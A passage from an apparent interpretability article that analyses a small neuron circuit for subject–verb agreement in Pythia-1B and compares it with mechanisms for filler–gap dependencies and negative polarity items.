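The researchers found the circuit with 16 subject nouns and one sentence pattern, then tested it on others:

| Test | Example | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Original pattern | The guard near the doctors | 83% |
| Relative clause about the subject | The guard that liked the doctor | 89% |
| Relative clause with its own subject | The guard that the doctor liked | 80% |
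| Nothing between subject and verb | The guard | 78% |
| Sentences from Wikipedia | The origins of Imagism | 82% |
| 13 new subject nouns | The lawyer near the doctors | 82% |
| 36 new verbs | "runs" or "run" after the original pattern | 85% |
| Adverb before the verb | The guard near the doctors often | 42% |

The circuit clearly doesn't depend on particular nouns or verbs, and it works in ordinary text, although that test used only 80 sentences from Wikipedia. When an adverb comes right before the verb, swapping the circuit's activations weakens the model's preference for the original verb but no longer reverses it. The researchers suspect that the last eight neurons work only when the preceding word is a noun. If so, the model must use other neurons after an adverb such as "often", and a full account of agreement would need several sets of neurons.

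The researchers don't present the circuit as the complete mechanism. A second attention head and neurons at the preposition also carry number. The researchers left out the first feedforward layer, where replacing all activations at the subject with averages damaged predictions in general. They suspect that this layer works out whether the noun is plural and that their circuit mainly carries the result to the verb. They also adjusted the set of neurons by hand, adding a few that another method had identified and then removing, from the resulting 21, three that made little difference. They studied only one phenomenon, in English.

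Another set of neurons might do equally well. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used an automatic method to find circuits of attention heads and feedforward layers in five Pythia models. For subject–verb agreement, the circuits' connections differed depending on how common the words in the test sentences were, but the connections found with one group of words generally also worked for the others. A core that most of the circuits shared was nearly as accurate as the full circuits. The researchers conclude that such methods pick one of many interchangeable circuits. They didn't study single neurons, but removing the least useful neurons one by one, as was done in Pythia-1B, could involve similar arbitrary choices.

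### Does any of them deserve the name "agreement neuron"?

Agreement is a relation between a subject and a verb, and none of the 18 neurons in Pythia-1B represents that relation. The first ten respond to plural nouns before the model has reached the verb, so a contrast between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences can miss them. The last eight respond to a number signal and change the scores of verbs, but they never compare the subject with a verb that is already in the sentence.

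The plural detectors may also help the model predict pronouns, since a plural noun like "guards" takes "themselves" rather than "himself", and "they" rather than "he". Researchers could swap the ten neurons' activations and see whether the model's pronoun predictions change too. If the predictions do change, the neurons are better described as detecting plurals than as handling agreement.

The name fits the two LSTM units better. Each stores the subject's number, keeps it while the model reads other nouns, and uses it to choose the verb form. An LSTM unit can do all this because it has a memory. In a transformer, attention has to carry the number from the subject to the verb, which splits the task among at least three components. Gemma's neuron 2069 performs only the last step, though for both singular and plural verbs.

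A score that compares grammatical phrases, such as "The guard" and "The guards", can still find neurons like these. For six of the ten plural detectors in Pythia-1B, average activation differed more between plural and singular nouns than it did for any other neuron in the same layer, so such a score would have given good candidates for ablation or patching.

### Do other rules have such small circuits?

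Agreement may be an unusually easy case, because the model has to carry just one property with two values from one word to another. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* compares two harder phenomena, using activation patching on attention heads and whole feedforward layers.

The first is filler–gap dependencies. The sentence can end after "The man knows who the teacher liked", but "The man knows that the teacher liked" needs an object such as "her". The researchers tested seven constructions of this kind, including questions and relative clauses. In Pythia-1B, the same three heads, two in layer 7 and one in layer 9, carried the information about the filler in all seven. They found similarly localized mechanisms in larger Pythia models and in Gemma 3.

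Multiplying the activations of these three heads by up to 1.5 generally improved accuracy on BLiMP's filler–gap sets, unless accuracy was already close to 100%. The same change also improved accuracy on island effects, binding and quantifiers, and on agreement when another noun came between subject and verb. The heads may therefore help with sentence structure in general. One of them, head 6 in layer 7, appears to be the third most important head for agreement in the fully trained Pythia-1B, though it scored only 6.4%, compared with 67.1% for the main head.

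Negative polarity items such as "any" gave a different result. Words like "no", "if" and "only" all make "any" acceptable, but the researchers found no single mechanism shared by the eight constructions. The most important heads and layers varied, and information moved earlier in some constructions than in others. They suggest that the model has to combine structure with meaning, and that it does this differently for each construction.

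Neither result shows how many neurons these rules require. A feedforward layer in Pythia-1B has 8,192 neurons, so an important layer could contain five relevant neurons or thousands. Filler–gap dependencies seem the better candidate for a small circuit, since the constructions share a few heads. Researchers could use relevance patching to rank neurons separately for each construction, then test whether neurons selected with questions also control the model's predictions in relative clauses. For negative polarity items, the same test might find separate small circuits for "no" and "if", even if no small circuit covers both.
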